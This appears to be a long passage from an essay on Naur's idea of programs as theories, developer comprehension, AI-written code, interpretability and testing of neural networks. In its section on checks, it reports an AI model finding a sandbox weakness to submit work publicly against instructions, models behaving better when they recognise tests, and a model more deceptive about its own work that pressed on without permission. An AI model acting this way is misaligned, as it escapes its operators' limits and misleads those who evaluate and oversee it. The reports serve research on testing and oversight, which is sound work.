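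### What a program theory contains

Naur took his idea of a theory from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, a person has a theory of an activity if she can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. To have Newton's mechanics in this sense, she must not only know that force equals mass times acceleration, but also see how the law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognise other cases like them. Naur thought that no set of rules could capture this recognition, any more than rules can capture the likeness between two faces.

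According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that its documents alone don't make possible. She can explain how each part of the program relates to the activity it serves. She can say why each part is as it is. When someone asks for a change, she can see which existing facility it resembles and fit it into the design.

A hypothetical library's lending program stores a reservation as a loan that has not started, and the library now wants to hire out rooms. A programmer who knows the design may treat a room booking as another future loan, while a newcomer may build a separate booking system. Both versions work at first, and a test of their behaviour might find no difference. But the newcomer's version has two sets of rules about clashing dates, which later programmers must keep consistent.

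Naur's main evidence was the history of a compiler. A second team wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language and a different computer. They had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and a contract for advice from the original team. In several major cases, the second team proposed patches that ignored facilities already in the compiler and would have destroyed its power and simplicity. The original team saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives, so the second team got the compiler it wanted. Later, other programmers in the second team's organisation took over without the original team's guidance. After about ten years, a member of the original team learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible but that shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

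The documents had discussed the overlooked facilities at length, so some of the missing knowledge was written down, but motivated professionals still failed to see where it applied. The case is better evidence that readers can't always use what they read than that nobody could have written the knowledge down.

Naur's other case was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored factories. The manufacturer's programmers who diagnosed faults had worked on it full-time for years. They relied almost entirely on memory and the annotated code, and could not think of any other document that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly ran into problems that the manufacturer's programmers easily resolved. These are only two cases, which Naur chose because they had come to seem significant to him, and he did not count how many handovers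 went well.

From such cases he concluded that a program lives as long as a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and dies when that team breaks up. A dead program can still run and produce useful results, but its death becomes visible when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Keeping a program alive requires newcomers to work alongside people who already know it, much as music students learn by playing under a teacher's supervision.

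### Recovering a program without its authors

Naur wrote that reviving a program's theory from its documentation alone was "strictly impossible". He then softened this slightly, calling revival costly at best and warning that the new theory might differ from the original programmers' theory and not quite fit the code. He advised organisations to discard the old program and let the new team solve the problem from scratch.

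People have nevertheless recovered a great deal from programs whose authors they could not consult. In 2019, fans of the video game *Super Mario 64* published source code, reconstructed from the finished game, that compiles to exactly the same bytes. The match proves that they got the instructions right, but not that their function names correspond to anything the original programmers had in mind.

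For *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems* (2021), Levy and Feitelson interviewed 11 experienced developers, managers and architects, then surveyed 56 professionals, most of whom worked in Israel. Eight of the 56 had also been interviewed. Almost all the interviewees distinguished black-box comprehension, knowing what a component does, from white-box comprehension, knowing how it does it. A few described a further level, which Levy and Feitelson called "unboxable" comprehension. It includes the assumptions and considerations behind a design, which nobody can reconstruct from the code. For example, a file system's code shows whether a program waits for the disk, but it may not show why the author chose to make it wait.

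One of the developers said that people could still fix bugs in some modules of his project, although nobody understood their philosophy any more. A manager had employed people who could easily debug systems they knew very little about. Naur's claim therefore looks too sweeping if it covers everything a maintainer needs. It is more convincing for the reasons behind a design, which the developers also said they lost when a colleague left. A team that doesn't know those reasons can often repair a program, but is more likely to introduce new faults when extending it.

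### How developers come to understand code

If documents could carry a program's theory, developers would presumably rely on them heavily. In *Measuring program comprehension*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018) recorded the computer activity of 78 professional developers on seven projects for 3,148 working hours. They sorted the activity into navigation, editing, comprehension and other, and found that comprehension took about 58% of the time. Senior developers spent a smaller share of their time on it than juniors. Naur would have expected this, but the seniors may also have had different tasks. *Source Code Comprehension* (2023), a review of the research, mentions another analysis that put the share at about 70%, based on 740 sessions by 18 developers. Both percentages depend on how researchers classify clicks and pauses, and a developer may look at a page without learning anything from it.

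The review also describes a study in which researchers observed and interviewed 28 professional developers and surveyed 1,477 others. The developers trusted source code more than documentation. They did not use specialized tools for understanding programs, preferring compilers and text editors. *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022) adds that programmers also draw on the internet and on each other, and that they look for what their current task requires and seldom set out to learn a whole system.

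Developers want documentation despite its poor reputation. In his thesis on the same 11 interviews, *Understanding Large-Scale Software*, Levy (2018) asked people to rank six aids, such as source code, sample code and design documents, for different tasks. For a single function, they ranked the source code and its comments highest. For maintaining a package, a large group of related code, they most often chose the design document. Yet Levy and Feitelson found that design documents often did not exist, and that developers distrusted many of those that did.

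Levy explains part of this distrust by pointing out that a compiler ignores comments, so a program runs just as well when its comments are wrong, and nobody has to correct them. Sample code is more reliable because it has to compile. Some developers also saw little point in studying a system deeply when 50 colleagues were changing it, and preferred to learn each part when they needed it.

Conversation fills many of the gaps. Aranda Garcia (2010) concluded in a doctoral thesis that documentation and formal processes are poor substitutes for informal communication. He also found that informal communication scales badly, so organisations become less effective as they grow. A project needs documents most when it has grown too large for people to rely on talking to each other, but the interviews suggest that those documents will often be out of date.

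### Causes in place of reasons

A trained network never had authors who held a theory of it. Someone who asks why a program reads data in blocks of 4,096 bytes may learn that an engineer matched the disk's block size to avoid extra reads. No engineer had a reason for making a direction in a network's twelfth layer represent sarcasm, so someone who asks about it can learn only the cause, which is that the adjustments that produced the direction reduced the error during training.

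The causes may still be well recorded. Developers know the objective they trained the network on, and they can keep the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. A series of checkpoints resembles a codebase's change history without the messages in which programmers explain their edits. Barez and colleagues cite an argument by Naomi Saphra, a co-author, that researchers can fully understand a network's internals only if they know how those internals developed. Researchers who examine only the final version may misjudge what a structure does or where it came from.

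One method, TracIn, uses checkpoints to estimate how much a training example influenced a later prediction. At each checkpoint, researchers calculate two gradients, g for the training example and h for the prediction they want to explain. A gradient lists how the error would change if each parameter rose slightly. They multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results, then add the totals for all the checkpoints:

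influence ≈ Σ g(checkpoint) · h(checkpoint)

In a network with two parameters, the dot product of the gradients (1, 2) and (2, 1) is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, so learning from the training example would also improve the prediction. For (1, 2) and (−2, 1) it is 0, so the example would make almost no difference. The result shows which data mattered and at what stage, but not the mechanism they produced.

Retraining gives stronger evidence but is much more expensive. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained three models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on differently filtered data. Filtering removed knowledge that the researchers used as a proxy for dangerous biological capabilities, so they could attribute that knowledge to the data they had removed. Few researchers can afford such an experiment at a realistic scale. It also differs from asking a programmer about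 code, because it explains why the model has a capability but not why its circuits have the form they do.

### Theories built afterwards

Biologists are used to studying systems that have no documentation. In the seventeenth century, William Harvey used dissection, experiments and arithmetic to work out that the heart pumps blood around the body. He had no design document, and later biologists explained the heart's origin by evolution, which does not act for reasons either. If people can build a theory of an organ after the fact, they may be able to do the same for a circuit in a neural network.

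Naur's objection that a revived theory may differ from the authors' theory doesn't apply to a neural network, because it had no authors. A revived theory can still fail to match the network, but researchers can test it by changing a component and checking whether the output changes as the theory predicts. Naur's advice to discard the program and start again would help very little, because programmers build a theory as they write a new program, while training a new network produces another network that nobody understands.

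A theory in Naur's sense must also help people answer new questions, and the explanation of one small network has done this. The network, which learned modular addition with Fourier transforms, shows a pattern called grokking. It gets the training examples right early on but does little better than guessing on new ones until much later, when its accuracy on them rises sharply. After working out the finished mechanism, researchers used it to define a progress measure, a number that tracks how far the mechanism has formed, and applied the measure to earlier checkpoints. They found that the mechanism had been growing gradually while accuracy on new examples stayed flat.

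Other researchers then explained grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises answers and one that calculates them. Training penalised large weights, which eventually favoured the calculating circuit because it needed smaller weights for the same performance. The theory predicted two effects that nobody had observed. If they trained a successful network further on far fewer examples, memorising would need smaller weights than calculating, and the network should lose its ability to handle new cases. With an intermediate number of examples, it should generalise only partly. Experiments confirmed both predictions, so the researchers could say how the network would respond to changes it had not yet undergone.

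However, they were working with a tiny network and one narrow task. Barez and colleagues caution that language models are trained under very different conditions, and that nobody has shown the quantitative conclusions about grokking apply to them. The example shows that a theory built afterwards can be a real one, but it provides no estimate of how many such theories a frontier model would need or how long people would take to build them.

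### How explanations go out of date

A programmer who changes a line of code leaves a record of which line changed, who changed it and usually why. A colleague who documented that part can check the edit to see whether her document is still accurate. If the edit changes none of the code she described or depended on, she normally doesn't need to update the document.

After a network's first long training run, developers usually fine-tune this base model, which means training it further on a smaller collection of examples, perhaps to make it follow instructions. Fine-tuning can change every weight slightly, so a list of the changes might contain billions of small numbers and no explanations. Most of the changes may be harmless, but the list alone does not show which ones matter.

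Suppose a feature's direction turns during training, but an old probe, a simple detector, still reads along the old direction. If nothing else interferes, the reading falls to the original strength times the cosine of the angle. A turn of 30 degrees leaves 87% of the signal, 60 degrees leaves half, and 90 degrees leaves none, even though the network could still represent the concept perfectly well. Barez and colleagues report that probes and sparse autoencoders trained at one checkpoint perform worse on another.

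More reassuringly, features tend to begin as noisy patterns and become coherent. Their directions keep drifting for a while after their meanings have settled, but eventually stabilise. Networks trained from different random seeds mostly acquire similar representations at similar times. An explanation made late in training is therefore more likely to last than one made early.

A model's circuits can change during training even when its behaviour does not. In some models, the algorithm persisted while the components that carried it out changed. Induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by finding its earlier occurrence, can turn into heads that represent the task a prompt demonstrates. If an owner had documented the first role, her description would then be accurate only for an earlier version of the model. Her tests of what the model could do might still pass, so she would have no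 reason to suspect that the description was out of date. Barez and colleagues therefore treat an explanation confirmed at one checkpoint as unproven at others.

### Comparing one model with another

Researchers call the search for features or circuits that differ between two models "model diffing", after the "diff" programs that list the changes between two files. In the simplest version, they run a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same prompts and compare their features using a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model. They can then intervene on the features that have become much stronger in the fine-tuned model to see which affect its behaviour. In one case, they found features responsible for misaligned behaviour this way. The base model's autoencoder evidently remained useful after fine-tuning, although it could not have contained an entirely new feature.

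A stronger feature may reflect the new texts rather than the new model. To separate the two, researchers can train a dictionary in stages.

| Stage | Model | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Base | Base training data |
| 1 | Base | Fine-tuning data |
| 2 | Fine-tuned | Base training data |
| 3 | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuning data |

The model has not changed at stage 1, so a feature that appears then can come from the texts alone. A feature that appears only at stage 3 is more likely to have come from fine-tuning.

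These methods need activations of the same size, which two generations of a model may not have. A crosscoder gets around this by learning one list of features for both models, with a separate direction for each feature in each model. If a and b are the two models' activations on the same text, then

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

b ≈ f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ + …

Both lines use the same strengths f, but the directions d belong to the old model and the directions e to the new one. If d₁ is almost zero and e₁ is not, the first feature seems to exist only in the new model. If both are substantial, the feature may exist in both models, and its old label may still apply.

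Crosscoders can show false differences between two models. A common training penalty discourages long directions, so it can shrink a faint but real contribution from the old model to zero, which makes an old feature look new. Limiting the number of active features in a different way reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Fine-tuning can also rotate a feature, so that the model represents it differently, and dictionary methods can't yet distinguish a rotated feature from a new one.

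Ordinary software has a mild form of this difficulty. Git, the program most teams use to record changes, does not store renames but infers them by comparing the contents of the old and new files. Programmers can settle a doubtful case by reading both files, but researchers comparing two feature directions have nothing so easy to read. Suppose a comparison finds a feature for confessing past faults only in a fine-tuned model. Barez and colleagues point out that the fine-tuned model may not use it, and that the base model may have other representations that could produce confessions.

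In another approach, which ignores the internals, a language model reads many pairs of answers to the same prompts, groups the differences and describes them in words. In a test reported by Barez and colleagues, this approach matched a method based on sparse autoencoders on many measures and found more abstract differences. It needs no access to the weights, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. But it can find only differences that the prompts bring out, and it will not show whether an owner's account of a circuit is still correct.

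It seems reasonable to reuse old labels and circuits as hypotheses for fine-tuned versions of the same model, and to retest the important ones. Most of the evidence on drift comes from checkpoints of a single training run, so it gives less reason to expect that explanations will still hold in the next generation of models.

### When AI writes the code

Software teams used to get much of their understanding as a by-product of writing code. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the company's own and does not measure how closely employees had studied the code. Reviewers can build a theory of code they did not write, but they have to do it deliberately.

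Researchers call the resulting gap cognitive debt or comprehension debt. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) quotes another paper's working definition of cognitive debt as the accumulated difference between what a person or team understands and what their work requires them to understand. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) distinguishes cognitive debt from intent debt, the loss of recorded goals and reasons. Naur would have recognised both, though he doubted that anybody could record all the reasons.

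There is still little experimental evidence. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, asked 15 graduate students to add features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines. Each student had 30 minutes to add one feature without help and 30 minutes to add a similar one with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. After each feature, they answered eight questions about the code, such as what would happen if someone removed a particular block. With Copilot, the students worked faster and their code passed more tests, but their understanding did not improve significantly.

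This does not show that Copilot reduced understanding. Everyone used it second, after half an hour in the same codebase, so practice may have raised the second set of scores and hidden a loss, or tiredness may have lowered them. After writing code, students with higher comprehension scores went back to inspect it 4.7 times as often as the others. Inspecting it may have helped them understand, or they may have known what to inspect because they understood more. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* cites a controlled study with a clearer result. People steered by AI completed their tasks but were significantly worse at explaining what they had done and applying it elsewhere.

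*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build AI agents for software engineering, found that some teams knowingly accepted working code they did not understand. One developer said that when such code had a bug, he had an AI analyse and fix it, then ran tests to check that nothing else had broken. This keeps the program running, but the team learns nothing from the repair and will need the AI again next time.

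Researchers disagree about where the theory of such a program could exist. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) points out that, in Naur's view, a coding agent cannot learn the theory and the programmer must hold all of it. The paper proposes instead that well-written prose can convey a theory, and presents a programming language designed for this purpose. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) takes the opposite position from Naur, arguing that because coding agents remember nothing from one session to the next, the theory has to exist outside them, mainly in the code, where people and machines can inspect and run it.

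*Knowledge as Code* shows a need more clearly than it shows that code can meet it. The second team in Naur's compiler story also had the code, along with a long discussion of the design, and still overlooked what mattered. An agent has one advantage over that team because it can reread the documents before every change. Experiments could test whether it would then recognize which existing facility a new demand resembles, for instance by repeating Naur's case with agents as the second team and the original developers as judges.

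The blog essay *Nobody knows how the whole system works* takes a calmer view of the loss. It accepts that AI will make matters worse, but argues that people have always understood complex technology only partially. Its example is the interview question of what happens when someone types a web address and presses Enter. A full answer would run from network protocols down to the transistors in the processor, and nobody can give one. The essay also cites the programmer Bruce Perens, who observed that many developers already have wrong ideas about how processors and operating systems work.

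Several readers replied that nobody had expected one person to know everything. An engineer could ignore the other parts because she knew her own and the people who knew the others would respond if something failed. One reader complained that people who were supposed to know a part had now discovered they could have a machine produce it without knowing how it worked. Simon Wardley similarly replied that developers have always delegated work to libraries and compilers, but now they are delegating comprehension too.

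The readers have the better argument about collective understanding, because it depends on whether the group covers all the parts, however little each member knows. But they overstate how well people understood software in the past. The Linux kernel has subsystems without maintainers, many projects depend on one or two people, and Levy and Feitelson's developer knew of modules that nobody understood. Still, somebody usually understood those parts at the start. When a team merges code without studying it, there may never have been anyone who understood it, and in that respect the code is like a newly trained network.

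It remains much easier to recover, because AI-written code normally has meaningful names and arrives in separate edits, and an engineer who needs to understand one function can read it. Teams could also ask the agent to record its reasons with every change. Wardley doubts such records, since he thinks these systems can only generate plausible-sounding explanations for code they have already produced. An engineer can check a stated reason against what the code does, but it is much harder to check whether the agent wrote the code for that reason.

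## Tests and other checks used where understanding is incomplete

The developer who had an AI repair code he didn't understand ran tests afterwards to check that nothing else had broken. In most software teams, nobody has read the whole program, so the team uses tests, reviews and cautious releases to find mistakes that nobody noticed in the code. These checks work well for ordinary software, partly because people know a good deal about how its parts fit together. Researchers who test neural networks know much less about how a network's parts fit together.

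### How software teams share out the checking

Suppose a programmer changes the way a library's lending program calculates fines. She writes unit tests, each of which checks that one small piece of code gives the expected result for a chosen input. She also runs integration tests, which exercise several parts together. These might show that the program calculates the new fine correctly but puts the decimal point in the wrong place when it prints letters to borrowers. Finally, she reruns the team's old tests, called regression tests, to check that the change has not brought back a fault somebody had already fixed.

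A colleague then reviews the change and may notice something no test covers, for example that the library stopped fining children last year. If he approves it, the team begins a staged release, installing the new version at one branch for a week before sending it to the others. If something goes wrong, they roll back to the old version.

| Check | What it is good for | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
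| Unit test | Wrong results from one piece of code | Inputs nobody tried, wrong expectations |
| Integration test | Mismatches between parts | Rare combinations of circumstances |
| Regression test | The return of old faults | New kinds of fault |
| Review | Wrong purpose, poor design | Small details in a long change |
| Staged release | Problems that appear only in real use | Slow or rare problems |
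| Rollback | Stopping further harm | Harm that has already happened |

Staged release and rollback require hardly any understanding of the code, since a team can withdraw a faulty version without knowing what is wrong with it. Developers of AI models can therefore use both methods too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal release of a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one case, employees gave the model a benchmark task and told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. The benchmark's instructions said to submit results to a public code repository, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then submitted its work.

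OpenAI responded to this and similar incidents with steps that did not require anyone to explain the model's weights. It paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

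The replays were weaker than ordinary regression tests because, as OpenAI notes, the model would not necessarily attempt the same misbehaviour twice, whereas a working calculator always gives the same answer to the same input. Withdrawing the model also could not undo everything it had done. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. This was harmless, but it would not have been if the model had published somebody's passwords.

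### Why a few tests can cover a lot of code

Suppose a library charges nothing for the first 14 days of a loan and 20 pence for each day after that, up to a maximum of £10. The code that calculates the fine has three cases, and the fine reaches its maximum on day 64. A tester might try days 14, 15, 30, 63 and 65, and feel fairly confident about every other day. Day 30 is good evidence about day 31 because the same line of code calculates both. Testers use the term "equivalence class" for a set of inputs that a program treats the same way. They concentrate on the borders between classes, where a programmer can easily write "less than" instead of "less than or equal to".

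This confidence comes as much from reading the code as from the tests. If someone added a line that charged £1,000 on day 37, all five tests would still pass, but anyone who read the code would see it at once.

Large programs are harder to test because faults can depend on several conditions at once. A program might fail only when the printer is offline and the borrower has two accounts. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, and real programs have many more settings. In 2004, Rick Kuhn and two colleagues published figures on how many conditions had to combine to trigger the known faults in several kinds of software. The table gives the share of faults that needed no more than the stated number of conditions.

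| Conditions | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| 5 | – | 99% | 96% | – |
| 6 | – | 100% | 100% | – |

If few faults require more than three conditions to occur together, testers can skip most full combinations of settings. Ten on/off settings contain 120 groups of three, and each group can be set in eight ways, which gives 960 three-setting combinations to cover. Each test covers 120 of these, one from each group, and 13 well-chosen tests can cover them all.

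The figures cover only faults that people had found and could diagnose. A fault that needed nine conditions might never have been noticed, so the real shares could be somewhat less favourable. The method also assumes that testers can list the relevant settings, which programmers usually can do because they wrote them.

### What a run of clean tests can establish

A tester who knows nothing about a program's structure can still pick inputs at random from those it will meet in use. If the program fails on a share p of such inputs, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on p, she finds the value for which this chance is only 5%:

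(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, she can be 95% confident that the program fails on no more than one input in a thousand. This is an upper bound, and the actual failure rate may be far lower. But if the program handles a million requests a day, the tests have not ruled out a thousand failures a day. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and that she would recognise a failure.

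Testing for long enough is impractical for systems that must almost never fail. In a 1993 paper, NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered life-critical software such as flight controls, for which a typical target is no more than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule above, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to about 34 years, and if the software were repaired during that time, the earlier hours might no longer count.

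Engineers might try to get around this by having separate teams write several versions of the program and assuming that the versions fail independently. Under that assumption, if two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that nobody can confirm the assumption without observing joint failures, which would be as rare as the failures the engineers wanted to rule out. In a 1980s experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson also ran 27 independently written versions of one program on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict, probably because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

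Filan made a similar assumption in his exchange with Shah, hoping that researchers could retrain a network's modules separately and leave only uncorrelated errors. Modules do different jobs, unlike Knight and Leveson's 27 versions, so their experiment does not refute him. It is still a reason to want evidence that the errors are independent before relying on their independence.

### A proof about a small component

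When testing is not enough, people can sometimes prove that software has the properties they need. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (a very small operating system core that manages memory and keeps other programs apart). Gerwin Klein and his colleagues in Australia announced the proof in 2009. They specified how the kernel should respond to every possible request and used a proof-checking program to show that the C code always follows that specification.

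The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Designing and writing it took a little over two person-years. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including work on tools that others could reuse. The project found 160 faults in the C code, only 16 of them through testing and early use. At the same rate per line, a proof for the Linux kernel's 19.2 million lines would take about 44,000 person-years, even if someone managed to write the specification.

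The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware worked correctly, though later work removed the assumption about the compiler. The proof also does not cover properties missing from the specification. Within these limits, it holds for every input, which no number of tests could establish.

A proof about one small part can support trust in a much larger system if that part controls what the others can do. An unreliable web browser remains unreliable when it runs on the seL4 kernel, but the kernel can prevent it from reading another program's memory, and nobody has to understand the browser to rely on that protection.

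### What changes when the program is a trained network

The library can state exactly what a correct fine is, but a developer who wants a language model to be helpful and honest has no standard that precise to test against, and two careful people may disagree about whether an answer passes. She also can't list the settings and test their combinations, because any word in the prompt could matter, as could its position or language.

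Testers of neural networks also lack equivalence classes. Two requests that mean the same thing to a person may lead to different computations in a network, and the borders between such cases are in the weights, where they are harder to read than a condition in code such as "if days are more than 14". Barez and colleagues therefore suggest rephrasing a prompt in several ways and checking whether the findings hold for every version. This helps, but it covers only the variations that somebody thinks of.

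Networks that score equally well in tests can also work differently. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that training data usually leaves several solutions open, and that these may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. They conclude that standard testing cannot provide assurance for widely used general systems. They also describe a reason why training might prefer the wrong solution even when the data favours the right one. According to a result from Bayesian statistics, the preferred solution is roughly the one with the lower value of

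n × error + complexity × ln n

where n is the number of examples. Suppose the intended solution has an error of 0.09 and a complexity of 40, while a shortcut has an error of 0.10 and a complexity of 10. With 1,000 examples, the intended solution scores about 366 and the shortcut about 169, so the shortcut wins. With 100,000 examples, the scores are about 9,460 and 10,115, and the intended solution wins. The result applies to idealised statistical inference, and researchers do not know how closely ordinary training follows it. But it is a plausible account of how a network could learn a slightly worse and much simpler rule that looked fine in tests.

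Unlike an ordinary program, a neural network can learn from its tests, because training text taken from the web may include the test questions. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that even one copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a model's score.

Some models also recognise that they are in a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported on an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of this, and more common when they made them less aware. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising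 the tests.

Later the same month, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13% of conversations in an automated audit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal representations connected with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Counts of such remarks probably understate how often a model recognises a test, because it can do so without mentioning it.

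The 3/n rule gives too low an upper bound on a model's failure rate if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, recognises 90% of tests, and never mistakes real use for a test. Then only about 300 of 3,000 tests without a failure are informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate in use rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test, the 3,000 results give no upper bound on that rate.

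A failed test remains good evidence that something is wrong. Thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* recounts that OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pressed on with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI didn't need a complete specification or a theory of the network to decide against releasing it. Deciding that a model is safe enough to release is much harder, because a clean result could mean either that the model behaves well or that it could easily tell it was being tested.

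### Testing an explanation of one mechanism

Researchers can also test what they think they know about a network's internals. An explanation might say that a certain circuit chooses the closing quotation mark in Python code. To find out whether the circuit is necessary, they ablate it, which means replacing its activations with reference values such as averages from other texts. To find out whether it is sufficient, they keep the circuit and replace everything else. Barez and colleagues turn these tests into scores:

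necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit / normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only the circuit / normal performance

Suppose the model normally chooses the right mark 96% of the time, but only 48% without the circuit and 90% with the circuit alone. The circuit then scores 0.5 for necessity and 0.94 for sufficiency. Guessing between two kinds of mark is right about half the time, so even a circuit that fully accounted for the model's choices would score only about 0.5 for necessity. Researchers need to know how accurate guessing is before they can interpret the score. Barez and colleagues also recommend removing random sets of components of the same size for comparison.

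Specificity, another score, is the circuit's effect on its own task divided by the sum of its effects on that task and several others. If removing the circuit lowers performance by 48 points on quotation marks, 2 on brackets and 10 on indentation, its specificity is 48/60, or 0.8. A researcher who had not thought to test indentation would report 48/50, or 0.96.

Swapping activations is a more precise test than removing them. Researchers run the model on one text that opens a string with a single quotation mark and another that opens it with a double one. They then rerun the model on the first text, replacing the circuit's activations with those from the second. If the explanation is right, the model should now close the string with a double quotation mark. For example, if the model gives a double mark a probability of 2% on the first text and 97% on the second, and the swap raises the first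 probability to 80%, then the swap has reproduced 78 of the 95 percentage points of difference, or 82%. This percentage becomes unreliable when the two original probabilities are nearly equal, because researchers are then dividing by a number close to zero.

A 2022 study examined how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The researchers traced the answer, "Mary", to a circuit of 26 attention heads. With the rest of the heads held at average values, this circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the correct name. But when the researchers removed the heads that copied the name to the output, other heads took over much of that work. Ablation alone would have made the original heads look less important than they normally are. An engineer could similarly underestimate the role of a power supply after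 unplugging it and seeing the computer keep running on a second one.

All these scores are averages over prompts that researchers chose, so they can hide rare exceptions, as the scores for feature labels do. Barez and colleagues also propose testing whether people who have an explanation make better predictions about inputs they have not seen than people who lack it. This test comes close to what Sharkey and colleagues mean by understanding, but such studies are expensive and also depend on the choice of inputs.

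For very small networks, researchers can use proof instead of sampling. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method called compact proofs, in which researchers turn an explanation into a program called the verifier. The verifier uses the network's weights and the explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. Wherever the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the verifier assumes the worst case, which lowers the minimum but keeps the guarantee true.

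*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried using explanations of how networks work to shorten proofs of their performance. It studied one-layer transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers, each with 64 possible values, a computer can test all 16.8 million inputs. With ten numbers, there would be more than 10¹⁸ inputs, too many to test in practice. The network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, so the verifier can instead consider each possible largest number and work out how badly the others could interfere.

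The researchers found that proofs based on more understanding needed less computation, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. They could not significantly shorten the part of the proof about copying, and the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight. They said a key obstacle was small unexplained errors that build up through a calculation. Like the work on seL4, this work proves something about the system that runs, but its guarantee concerns average accuracy on one toy task.

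### Guarantees on bounded domains

Neel Somani, who works on formal proofs about circuits, thinks researchers should aim for debuggability. By this he means being able to trace a failure to a mechanism, change that mechanism predictably, and prove that the change preserved the desired behaviour on a bounded domain (a precisely defined set of inputs). He rejects the goal of proving that a model will never produce harmful output, because no foreseeable method could cover every prompt, even if "harmful" were defined. He writes that research programs that depend on such proofs are "doomed to either vacuity or false confidence".

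Somani compares neural networks to Chrome, Google's web browser. Nobody can prove that Chrome will never crash, but engineers can prove that particular routines use memory safely, that its sandbox prevents certain kinds of escape, or that a patch removes a vulnerability without causing certain new ones. Somani wants to prove similar statements about networks, such as that no input in the domain can make a given circuit activate a forbidden feature.

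A single neuron shows how such a proof differs from a test. Suppose its output is max(0, 2x − y − 1), where x ranges from 0 to 1 and y from 2 to 3. The value of 2x − y − 1 is largest when x is 1 and y is 2, where it equals −1. This proves that the neuron is inactive on all of the infinitely many inputs in the domain, which a thousand random tests could only suggest.

Somani proposes extending the approach by dividing a network's computation into regions where it follows simple arithmetic, then using automated provers to join these regions into verified circuits. Provers have trouble with standard attention layers, so he suggests redesigning those layers. His project has proved some small circuits equivalent to readable programs. He accepts that the full method would produce a set of partial descriptions, and that several such sets might be equally valid.

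This would be a clear improvement on current practice for repairs. A developer who removed a fault could show that it was gone from the whole domain and that the domain's other behaviour had not changed, whereas now she can only rerun her tests. The approach also suits a large organisation, because different people could prove different statements and a computer could check every proof, so nobody would need to trust the person who wrote it.

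A large collection of such proofs would justify trust in the whole network only if their domains covered the requests people make. If they covered 99% of a million daily requests, 10,000 requests a day would have no guarantee, possibly including the strangest ones. Each proof also needs a domain that someone can define exactly, such as "every sequence of ten tokens from this list", which rules out domains like "every request from someone planning a crime".

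The proofs would also have to fit together. If a proof about one circuit assumes that another never sends it a value above 5, someone must also prove that assumption on the same domain. In Chrome, the operating system and the processor enforce many of these assumptions by blocking a program that reaches outside its own memory. A transformer has no such enforcement, since every layer can read the residual stream. Somani argues that a formal search would find any bypass within the domain. It would if it finished, but checking every route through a large model could require as much work as the global proof he wanted to avoid.

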